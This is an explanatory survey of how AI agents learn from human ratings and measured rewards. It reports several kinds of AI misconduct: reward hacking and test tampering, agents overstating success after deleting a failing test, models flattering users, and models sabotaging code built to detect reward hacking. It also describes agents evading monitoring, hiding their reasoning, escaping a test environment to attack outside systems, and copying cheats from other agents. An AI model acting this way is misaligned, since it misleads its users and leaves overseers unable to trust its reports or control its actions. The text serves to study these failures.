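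The raters had not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). In each of the three set-ups, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after training.

The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters relied more on tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test.

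Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by today's standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and nobody tested whether raters would have done better with more time. The programming reward only imitated human judgement, though it matched individual raters almost as well as they matched each other.

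Explanations may not solve the problem. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) used language models as raters and looked at wrong answers to school maths problems that these raters had accepted when they saw the answer alone. When the raters also saw an explanation from the model that wrote the answers, they judged these answers correctly 72% of the time before that model's preference training and 60% afterwards. Part of this drop may have come from the mistakes themselves, which may have become subtler as the model grew more accurate over its whole course of training. In a separate test on competition maths, 19 students judged 84% of answers correctly without an explanation and 81% with one.

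### Approval before the outcome

A customer may be pleased with a chatbot's advice and find out only later that it was bad. The rating then depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise it by encouraging false hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters a simulated outcome first, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main experiment, training worked like this:

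1. A chatbot advises a customer about three products. Only the chatbot can see their full features.
2. A simulated customer decides which product to buy, if any.
3. A language model simulates what happens next. The customer might learn, for example, that the new television lacks the 8K resolution they needed.
4. The simulated customer compares two such episodes and picks the better service, and the chatbot trains on these choices.

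Even if the simulation contains mistakes, it can remove the chatbot's incentive to mislead the customer, because those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

A language model made all the judgements used in training. Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people, who each shopped with one trained either on immediate approval or with hindsight. A customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a product with the feature, it was the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid.

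| | Trained on immediate approval | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers initially rated the two chatbots nearly the same, yet those who used the first would have done better on average by buying nothing. They were judging early and with only partial information, because they could not inspect the products. The experiment also made hindsight easy to apply, since a single fact settled whether a purchase was suitable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

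### Flattery

People also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Liang and colleagues took models trained only on shopping and gave them a general test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or go along with their views. The score, where lower is better, rose from 0.685 to 0.700 after training on immediate approval and fell to 0.667 after training with hindsight. Both changes are small, and the approval in training came from a simulated customer.

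A much larger case arose in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

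The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases.

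User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

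### Judging the steps

Grading each step can make a long run easier to judge, much as raters marked progress and errors in DeepMind's Playhouse. This shows where the agent went wrong, but each extra judgement is another chance for the rater to make a mistake. Suppose a rater wrongly marks 2% of good steps as mistakes. In a flawless run of 50 steps, the chance of at least one false mark is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.

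People can see an agent's steps and still miss its errors. In a second study, again with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways to summarise a finished run. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary based on the task's specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

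The researchers then built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. The time needed to find errors fell by 0.65 standard deviations, but accuracy rose by only 0.18, which they did not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, their confidence in the agent was 0.85 standard deviations higher than with the old interface. These figures are rough because there were so few participants. Still, an interface that makes people faster and more confident without making them more accurate could lead them to approve more wrong answers.

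### A model that criticises the answer

A second language model can point out problems for the rater to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained such a model, called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used PPO to train the critic against it.

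A critic trained on approval could learn to write critiques that merely sound convincing. The inserted bugs address this weakness because a contractor who knows about a bug can easily see whether the critique mentions it.

Contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with errors ChatGPT had made itself. More time and better tools are not always enough for people to find bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of 50 minutes per review, yet they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the critic did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries.

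The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but included more nonexistent and trivial ones. Contractors who edited the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied what kind of help raters need when the AI is already the better judge. People and an AI model with a search engine checked 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers for factual accuracy. The researchers ran the model up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They used people's ratings instead of the model's for the 280 sentences where the model was least confident.

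| Who judged | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people for the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with AI-selected evidence for the people | 91.3% |

The division of work helped because the AI was right on 60.5% of the uncertain sentences, while people's majority vote was right on 71.3%.

People relied too much on the AI assistant when it showed them its verdict, reasoning and confidence. They did better when it showed only search results and quotations. This helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But the benefit disappeared as people gained practice, and help that pushed them towards a verdict began to make them less accurate. Raters may therefore need different help as they gain experience.

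### Expert raters

Choosing better raters is another option. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers judged 900 chatbot responses. A single worker's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement), while a language model's scores agreed more closely with the workers' average (0.58). When the benchmark's designers reviewed cases where people and the model disagreed, they usually sided with the model. They suspect that the workers lacked knowledge or spent too little time.

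Experts disagree too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half the accepted papers.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore looked for reviewers who knew the exact question. They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers and confidently scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

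These reviews took days of expert time, so the study could cover only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work and may have favoured their own approach. Both papers were plainly poor, so the study did not test whether experts would notice a subtle error in a polished one. Even with these papers, the writing made the reviewing harder, and one reviewer found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important."

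AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the experts but listed the most serious ones among a large number of minor ones. Both papers deserved rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. It is therefore unclear whether they could be a cheap substitute for the experts.

### Checking agents at work

In everyday use, agent work rarely gets this much attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes research finding that many changes agents propose to shared code receive no review. When people get involved, they often steer the agent instead of checking its code independently.

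*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on code written by people. Reviewing the AI-written code therefore took more effort, but the reason might be worse code or more careful reviewers.

People also find it hard to return to a long run. Most participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent working and come back later, but they found its records long and repetitive. One said it was hard to go back after missing the point when they should have checked.

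Pointing reviewers to the important decisions may help. For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), reviewers checked records of agent sessions in which someone had already marked a critical decision and listed the evidence for it. Two rounds of review ended in agreement on 93 of 100 sessions. However, the reviewers did not have to find the critical decisions themselves, and finding them is harder than checking them when a record covers several days' work.

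*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the research on human oversight it draws on predates long-running agents. Much of it concerns programmers deciding whether to accept a single suggestion. An agent may instead edit several files, run commands and change its plan before anyone looks. Adding agents also does not add reviewers. The paper argues that checking the work must take less effort than accepting it unread, and that telling reviewers to be more careful will not achieve this.

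## Can measured outcomes replace human judgement?

If people misjudge complex work, developers can ask for fewer judgements and measure what the work achieves. A health agent, for example, could learn from its user's resting heart rate instead of a doctor's opinion of its advice. This removes the doctor's mistakes, but someone still has to choose what to measure, and the agent may find a way to improve the measurement without improving the user's health.

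### Judging before or after the consequences

David Silver and Richard Sutton made the best-known case for measured outcomes in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an agent's action before anyone knows its consequences. They argue that such ratings usually limit how good the agent can become, because it cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. A reward for winning at chess, by contrast, would reinforce a winning queen sacrifice even if average players would rate it a mistake.

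Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure the effects of an action. A language tutor could learn from its student's exam results, and an agent that designs materials could learn from their tensile strength. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting effects they have experienced, such as how a cake tasted. An expert who rates only the recipe is guessing at the result. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, customers who rated the chatbot after learning what they had bought gave grounded feedback.

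Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that learned to write mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs based on human work, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker is an unusually good source of reward, because a proof that passes is correct. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this type never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones.

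It is also uncertain how much human ratings limit an agent's performance. Most of the people who taught Deep TAMER to bowl ended up with agents that beat them. Raters can therefore train an agent to perform well beyond their own ability, as long as they can recognise good work. The argument that ratings limit agents is much stronger when raters can't do this, as with those who approved incorrect programs.

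### Letting the user choose the measurements

A single measurement seldom covers everything a user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a reward function that the user can steer. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward as a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The network is then adjusted based on the user's satisfaction, so a little human feedback guides much more automatic learning.

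Suppose the network starts by adding the user's daily steps, in thousands, to twice their hours of sleep. With invented figures for two training plans, the rewards are:

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Reward at first | Reward with double weight on sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10,000 | 8 hours | 26 | 42 |
| Punishing | 20,000 | 5 hours | 30 | 40 |

The agent recommends the exhausting plan. After a week the user complains of exhaustion, the network doubles the weight on sleep, and the moderate plan then scores higher. The correction works because the user feels the harm quickly and the network attributes the complaint to the right cause. A knee injury that appeared five years later would come too late to guide the correction. And if the agent could edit the step counter's records, changing the weight on sleep would not stop it from adding false steps.

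Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2025 with *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future agents may learn by reinforcement, but argues that Silver and Sutton have not found a reward that would make such agents safe. Letting user satisfaction determine the reward doesn't solve this problem, because an agent can also raise satisfaction by deceiving the user. An agent that plans far ahead might foresee that complaints would change its reward, and prevent the user from complaining.

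Silver and Sutton's essay comes closest to an answer. They expect developers to correct bad rewards step by step, much as people revise a target when they notice others gaming it. In their example, an agent rewarded for making paperclips would get a new reward once people showed concern, long before it had used up the Earth's resources. They add that real-world trials take time, which may slow the agent's progress, but they accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

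Their answer assumes that signs of concern arrive in time and that the agent does not interfere with them. Byrnes's objection assumes that a capable agent will come to pursue the reward itself, not just repeat the habits that earned it. Neither assumption is proven, but evidence from language models somewhat supports the second.

### A boat race and a coding test

Reward hacking means scoring highly in a way that the designers of the reward did not intend. The classic case is CoastRunners, a boat racing game on which OpenAI trained an agent in 2016. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions this case and quotes the reasoning of later OpenAI models that cheated on coding tasks during training. The two cases have the same structure:

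| | Boat race | Coding task |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers wanted | Finish the race quickly | Write a program that works |
| What they measured | Points for hitting targets along the course | Whether tests that call the program's main function get the right return value |
| What the agent did | Circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared | Decided to return success immediately whenever the input was empty |

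The boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players. Its circuit is a positive reward cycle like the pacing in front of the goal in the corridor, but a coded reward created this one.

The boat found its loop by trial and error. After its program repeatedly timed out, the language model identified what the tests did not check and wrote "Let's hack" in its reasoning. Such deliberate exploits are common in recent models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that evaluates the work. According to Rogero, 72% of the hacking episodes included an explicit justification, and the models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

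It also happens in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one session, a user asked an agent to convert a set of tests to a new format. The agent deleted a test that kept failing, then reported the conversion as complete. About 2% of sessions included serious cases of overstating success, and about the same share included serious cases of evading monitoring.

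### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of AI hazards. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

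The rates differ enormously. The tracker's front page gives those for the Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 models, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the others:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
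| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Developers can evidently reduce cheating greatly, at least on tests like these, but the rate depends heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan found no difference between them.

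A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In one environment built to tempt agents into taking a shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls them tentative, but they are a reason not to assume that a low rate in testing will hold in everyday use.

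Task difficulty also affects cheating. Rogero reports that in Thaman's benchmark, models that did not cheat on the standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. Findings conflict on whether more capable models cheat more.

### Learning to please the grader

A model that wants to satisfy its grader and a model that wants to do what its users intend will behave identically for as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this in three steps:

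1. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader wants one thing and the users or the company's leaders want the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

The difference between the copies shows whose preference the model follows. If R is how often the model shows some behaviour, the measure is:

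gap = R(grader wants it, the other party doesn't) − R(the other party wants it, the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents must give the grader and users opposing preferences, because if they mentioned only the grader, a model trying to help users might assume they wanted the same thing and change its behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did:

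| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the company's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was therefore very honest when it thought honesty would score well and very dishonest otherwise. It also showed a much larger gap than the early version in a second test, where it had an incentive to falsify a report.

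For a broader check, the researchers used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over training, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. When the documents set two of these rivals against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. The increase in siding with the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two, and nobody has established why.

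Højmark and colleagues examined several possible explanations for the change, including that the late version had simply absorbed the documents better, and concluded that none accounted for it. They had also tested the method on models trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. It was least reliable for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

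Training that rewards cheating strengthens a model's tendency to favour the grader. On one coding-style choice, the open-weight OpenAI model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points in the grader's favour, while a version trained to hack its rewards had a gap of 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

These results support part of Byrnes's objection, because training on measured success made a model more willing to act on its beliefs about the measurement. They don't show a model protecting its reward from correction. The released o3 also had safety training, which these versions lacked. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can learn behaviour that earns reward without representing the reward.

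### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

An agent that learns to cheat in training may also start to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's own training programme where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to deceive and to cooperate with malicious requests. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

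Safety training with human feedback then made the model behave well in ordinary conversations but not in more complex agent tasks. This is a weakness of using human approval to repair a bad environment reward, because the approval covered only the kind of situation that people had judged. The experiment shows what can happen once a model has learned to cheat, but not how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers told the model about the cheats and picked vulnerable environments.

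Another experiment, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, trained GPT-4.1 models to imitate examples of cheating that did little harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The two sets of tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the models had to generalise less than they would in real work.

One remedy from the Anthropic study is "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats, but because cheating is now allowed, it is less likely to learn to disobey or deceive people in other situations. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works and have found gaps in its protection. The method also leaves the bad reward in place, so the model still learns to cheat instead of doing the task.

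Agents can learn to cheat from each other without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round after they were told that work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, which some may have read as permission. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Agents then worked on a new problem with an empty record. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

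At DeepMind, 100 Gemini agents worked together on 71 mathematical conjectures. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that one agent found a flaw in the grader and that the exploit spread in 27 minutes. The agents were told not to cheat, but 14% did, and about a quarter of the agents reported it.

### When nobody can write the test

All of these agents had a test they could cheat on, but for many tasks a programmer couldn't write a test at all. The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022, which Shah, Wild and colleagues proposed in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), used four such tasks in the building game Minecraft. Agents had to find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, build a pen for animals next to a village, and build a house in the village's style.

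Even the cave is hard to test for. If the designer defined a cave as a dark place with stone overhead, an agent could dig a hole, cover itself and collect the reward. A program can detect falling water, but it has no simple rule for whether a waterfall is "scenic". The organisers therefore provided no reward. They supplied recordings of people doing the tasks, and judges compared videos of the finished attempts. The 2021 winners combined learned skills with hand-written rules for what to do in which order. In the 2022 contest, human players still did far better than the best agents.

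Open-ended research is a current example of work that needs human judgement. No program could decide whether the papers written by Kirgis and colleagues' agents had answered their research questions, so experts had to read them. Conference acceptance could be measured instead, but it is also a human judgement, and citations would arrive years after the work.

Delay is a general problem with real outcomes. As Silver and Sutton acknowledge, nobody can complete a drug trial overnight. A language exam at the end of term gives a tutor one number for months of lessons. That reward is sparse, and the agent can't practise a million times to compensate. Judging each lesson on the day is less accurate but gives much more information about which lesson went wrong.

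Many tasks lie in between, with a test that covers part of what matters. A unit test can show that a program gives the right answer for certain inputs, but the user may also want code that is readable and safe to change. As with the calendar check, passing the test is necessary for success but does not guarantee it.

### Repairing a bad measure

Developers usually start by hiding some of the tests, so that an agent can't write a program that merely recognises them. Subtler faults require more hidden tests. A program that is right on 80% of inputs has an 11% chance of passing 10 randomly chosen tests, but catching one that is right on 99% of inputs with 95% probability takes about 300. Each test needs a known correct answer and adds to the computing time of every attempt.

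Someone also has to keep the tests hidden. When the evaluation group METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. Models can also look up published answers. In a study that Rogero cites, a second model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at programming problems and classified 63% of the successful ones as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out.

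Cutting off access helps, but agents look for other routes. When the team behind the Chinese model Qwen blocked certain commands for reaching the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried different ones. The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to a test. According to Rogero, models in training at OpenAI had already been exploiting an internal software system for over two months, and the company noticed only when the system crashed. Preventing agents this capable from controlling their own reward means securing every computer they can reach.

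Instructions take almost no effort to add, but their effects are uneven. In a METR test from 2025, a model cheated in 80% of attempts. Asking it not to cheat made no difference, and asking it to use only methods the designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%. Instructions helped more in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. A detailed list of forbidden behaviour, with a warning that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

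Careful review in that study also revealed that, without the instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but truly solved only 26.1%. The auditors had to examine all 1,518 records individually to find this out.

Cheating can take up a very small part of a long record. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes Meta's HackBench, which contains 169 records of research agents that cheated. The cheating is real in 41 of them, and the researchers inserted it in the other 128. A record has 264 commands on average, and typically only one is a cheat. A person who spent 30 seconds on each command would need more than two hours to review one record, and over two million hours to review a training run of a million such attempts.

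AI reviewers are much cheaper but miss a lot of cheating. HackBench tests whether they can identify the exact commands an agent used to cheat, and scores them from 0 to 100, with lower scores for missing cheats or flagging innocent commands. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65, and all but one of the others scored below 53. A reviewer can also read an agent's written reasoning, where the intention to cheat is often plain. But if developers punish the agent for what it writes there, it may learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

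*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of this reviewing by planting known loopholes in tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Designers have to build the loopholes into each task, and the program catches only the cheats they planned for.

Catching a cheat may not stop other agents from copying it if they can see it. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Developers who run agents in teams may therefore need to remove rejected work from the shared record, but agents would then be unable to learn from honest failures that the reviewer had flagged by mistake.

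## How can environment rewards and human feedback be combined?

Many systems combine environment rewards with human feedback so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Designers can add the feedback to the reward, build it into the agent's value estimates, use it to choose actions, or store a person's actions as training data. This choice largely determines which signal has more influence on the agent when the two conflict.

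### Eight combinations in Mountain Car

In 2010, Knox and Stone tested eight combinations in Mountain Car. Trainers had already taught TAMER agents the task, which left a model Ĥ of each trainer's approval. A new agent then learned from the coded reward of −1 per step, using the Sarsa algorithm with help from this model:

| Method | Where Ĥ enters | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Reward | Adds w × Ĥ to every reward |
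| Potential bonus | Reward | Adds the change in the state's highest Ĥ after each step |
| Starting values | Value | Sets Q to a multiple of Ĥ before learning begins |
| Extra feature | Value | Uses Ĥ as one more input for estimating Q |
| Q augmentation | Value and action | Adds a multiple of Ĥ to Q whenever it uses Q |
| Extra action | Action | Gains the option "do what the trainer would like most" |
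| Action biasing | Action | Adds w × Ĥ to Q only when choosing an action |
| Control sharing | Action | Takes the trainer's favourite action with probability p |

The weight w and the probability p shrank by 2% after each episode, so the trainer's influence faded.

Knox and Stone compared each combination with Sarsa alone and TAMER alone, measuring total reward over 500 episodes and performance in the last 100. With a typical trainer's model, reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing did better than either algorithm alone on both measures. With the model from the best of 19 trainers, all four still did better than both in the last 100 episodes, but only action biasing and control sharing also earned more total reward than TAMER alone, which had performed well from the first episode. Sarsa alone did not catch up with most of the successful combinations even after 1,000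 episodes.

The other four methods were less useful. The extra feature made the agent worse than Sarsa alone. The extra action helped with the best trainer's model but hurt with the typical trainer's. Starting values helped a little, and the potential bonus had hardly any effect.

The successes depended on starting Q at about −120, roughly the total reward for a decent drive. Sarsa alone did better when Q started at 0, but when every step gives a reward of −1, estimates that start at 0 can only fall. An agent that follows its trainer's advice then lowers its estimates for the recommended actions first, which makes untried actions look better.

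### Why advice on actions can be safer

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the four successful methods in Mountain Car and in cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Action biasing and control sharing outperformed both learning from human feedback alone and learning from environment rewards alone on every measure in both tasks. They were also the least affected by badly chosen weights. In cart pole, reward shaping made no significant difference even at the best weight tested.

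The corridor example shows why. Suppose a trainer mistakenly praises stepping left in cell 3, and the designer gives this praise a weight of 0.5. If the agent adds the praise to its reward, a loop between cells 3 and 2 earns 0.5 every two steps. With γ = 0.9, the value of stepping left in cell 3 rises to 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.6. The error also spreads to cell 4, where turning back is now worth 2.4, more than the 1 for finishing.

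If the agent uses the praise only to choose actions, Q-learning can still find the true values in cell 3, which are 0.73 for left and 0.90 for right. The agent prefers left at first because 0.73 + 0.5 is more than 0.90. It steps right once the weight on the praise falls below 0.17. With a 2% cut per episode, this takes 54 episodes, if occasional random steps let the agent finish them. An agent whose reward included the praise could also recover as the weight faded, but it would first have to unlearn the inflated values.

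In both versions, the environment reward ultimately determines the agent's behavior, and the human model only guides it. But while the human model's weight is high, a trainer's mistakes can still lead the agent into harmful states or keep it from trying better actions.

In the 2010 tests, the trainers had finished before the agent began learning from coded reward. The 2012 study also let a trainer step in during learning, so the weight could no longer simply fade over time. Instead, the program kept a score between 0 and 1 for each region of the task. The score rose while the trainer was training there and decayed otherwise. The human model therefore had most influence in recently trained situations, and Sarsa controlled the agent in the others.

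One of the researchers acted as trainer, in sessions of about 8 minutes for Mountain Car and 15 for cart pole. Both action methods did better than Sarsa alone, and even in the least clear case, the reward was almost twice Sarsa's. Training helped most at the start, but an agent that had already learned something on its own also benefited. Three runs per condition were too few to establish statistical significance.

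### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding a human signal to the reward is safe if the additions cancel out. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 which bonuses have this property. The designer gives every state a potential Φ(s), and a step from s to s′ earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

States that end the run have a potential of 0. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a bonus of this form doesn't change which policies are optimal. They also proved that for any bonus of another form, there is some environment where it leads the agent to a policy that isn't optimal for the original reward.

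In the corridor, let the potential of cells 1 to 4 be the cell's number, and let the goal's be 0. With γ = 1, stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 earns 1 and stepping back costs 1, so the lap earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the step forward earns 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, the step back earns 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3, and entering the goal earns −4. Here are three routes from cell 3:

| Route | Discounted bonus | Return from the original reward |
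|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3 | 0.90 |
| One lap, then the goal | 0.6 − 1.17 + 0.486 − 2.916 = −3 | 0.73 |
| Pacing for ever | −0.57/(1 − 0.81) = −3 | 0 |

The total bonus is the same on every route because each step adds the discounted potential of the next state and the following step subtracts it. Only the negative of the starting potential remains, so the original reward alone decides which route is best.

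A person could supply the potentials by rating how promising each situation looks. Bad ratings might slow learning, but they could not change which behavior is optimal. GUIDE adds human reward to environment reward without this guarantee.

The guarantee also holds when the reward is faulty. In the boat race, a person could give high potentials to positions near the finish line, but circling in the lagoon would still bring the higher return. To correct the goal itself, human feedback must be able to change the best policy.

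Knox and Stone's potential bonus may have had so little effect because their trainers' feedback compared the actions in a state and gave little information about which states were better. The trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which does not use such information.

### Telling the agent which way to adjust

A person who doesn't know the exact right action can often say "more to the left". In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a network on such relative corrections. When the agent proposes an action, the network adjusts it repeatedly until the changes become very small, and the agent carries out the result. During training, the network guides every second episode. It stops after a fixed number of episodes, and the agent then continues learning from the environment reward without guidance.

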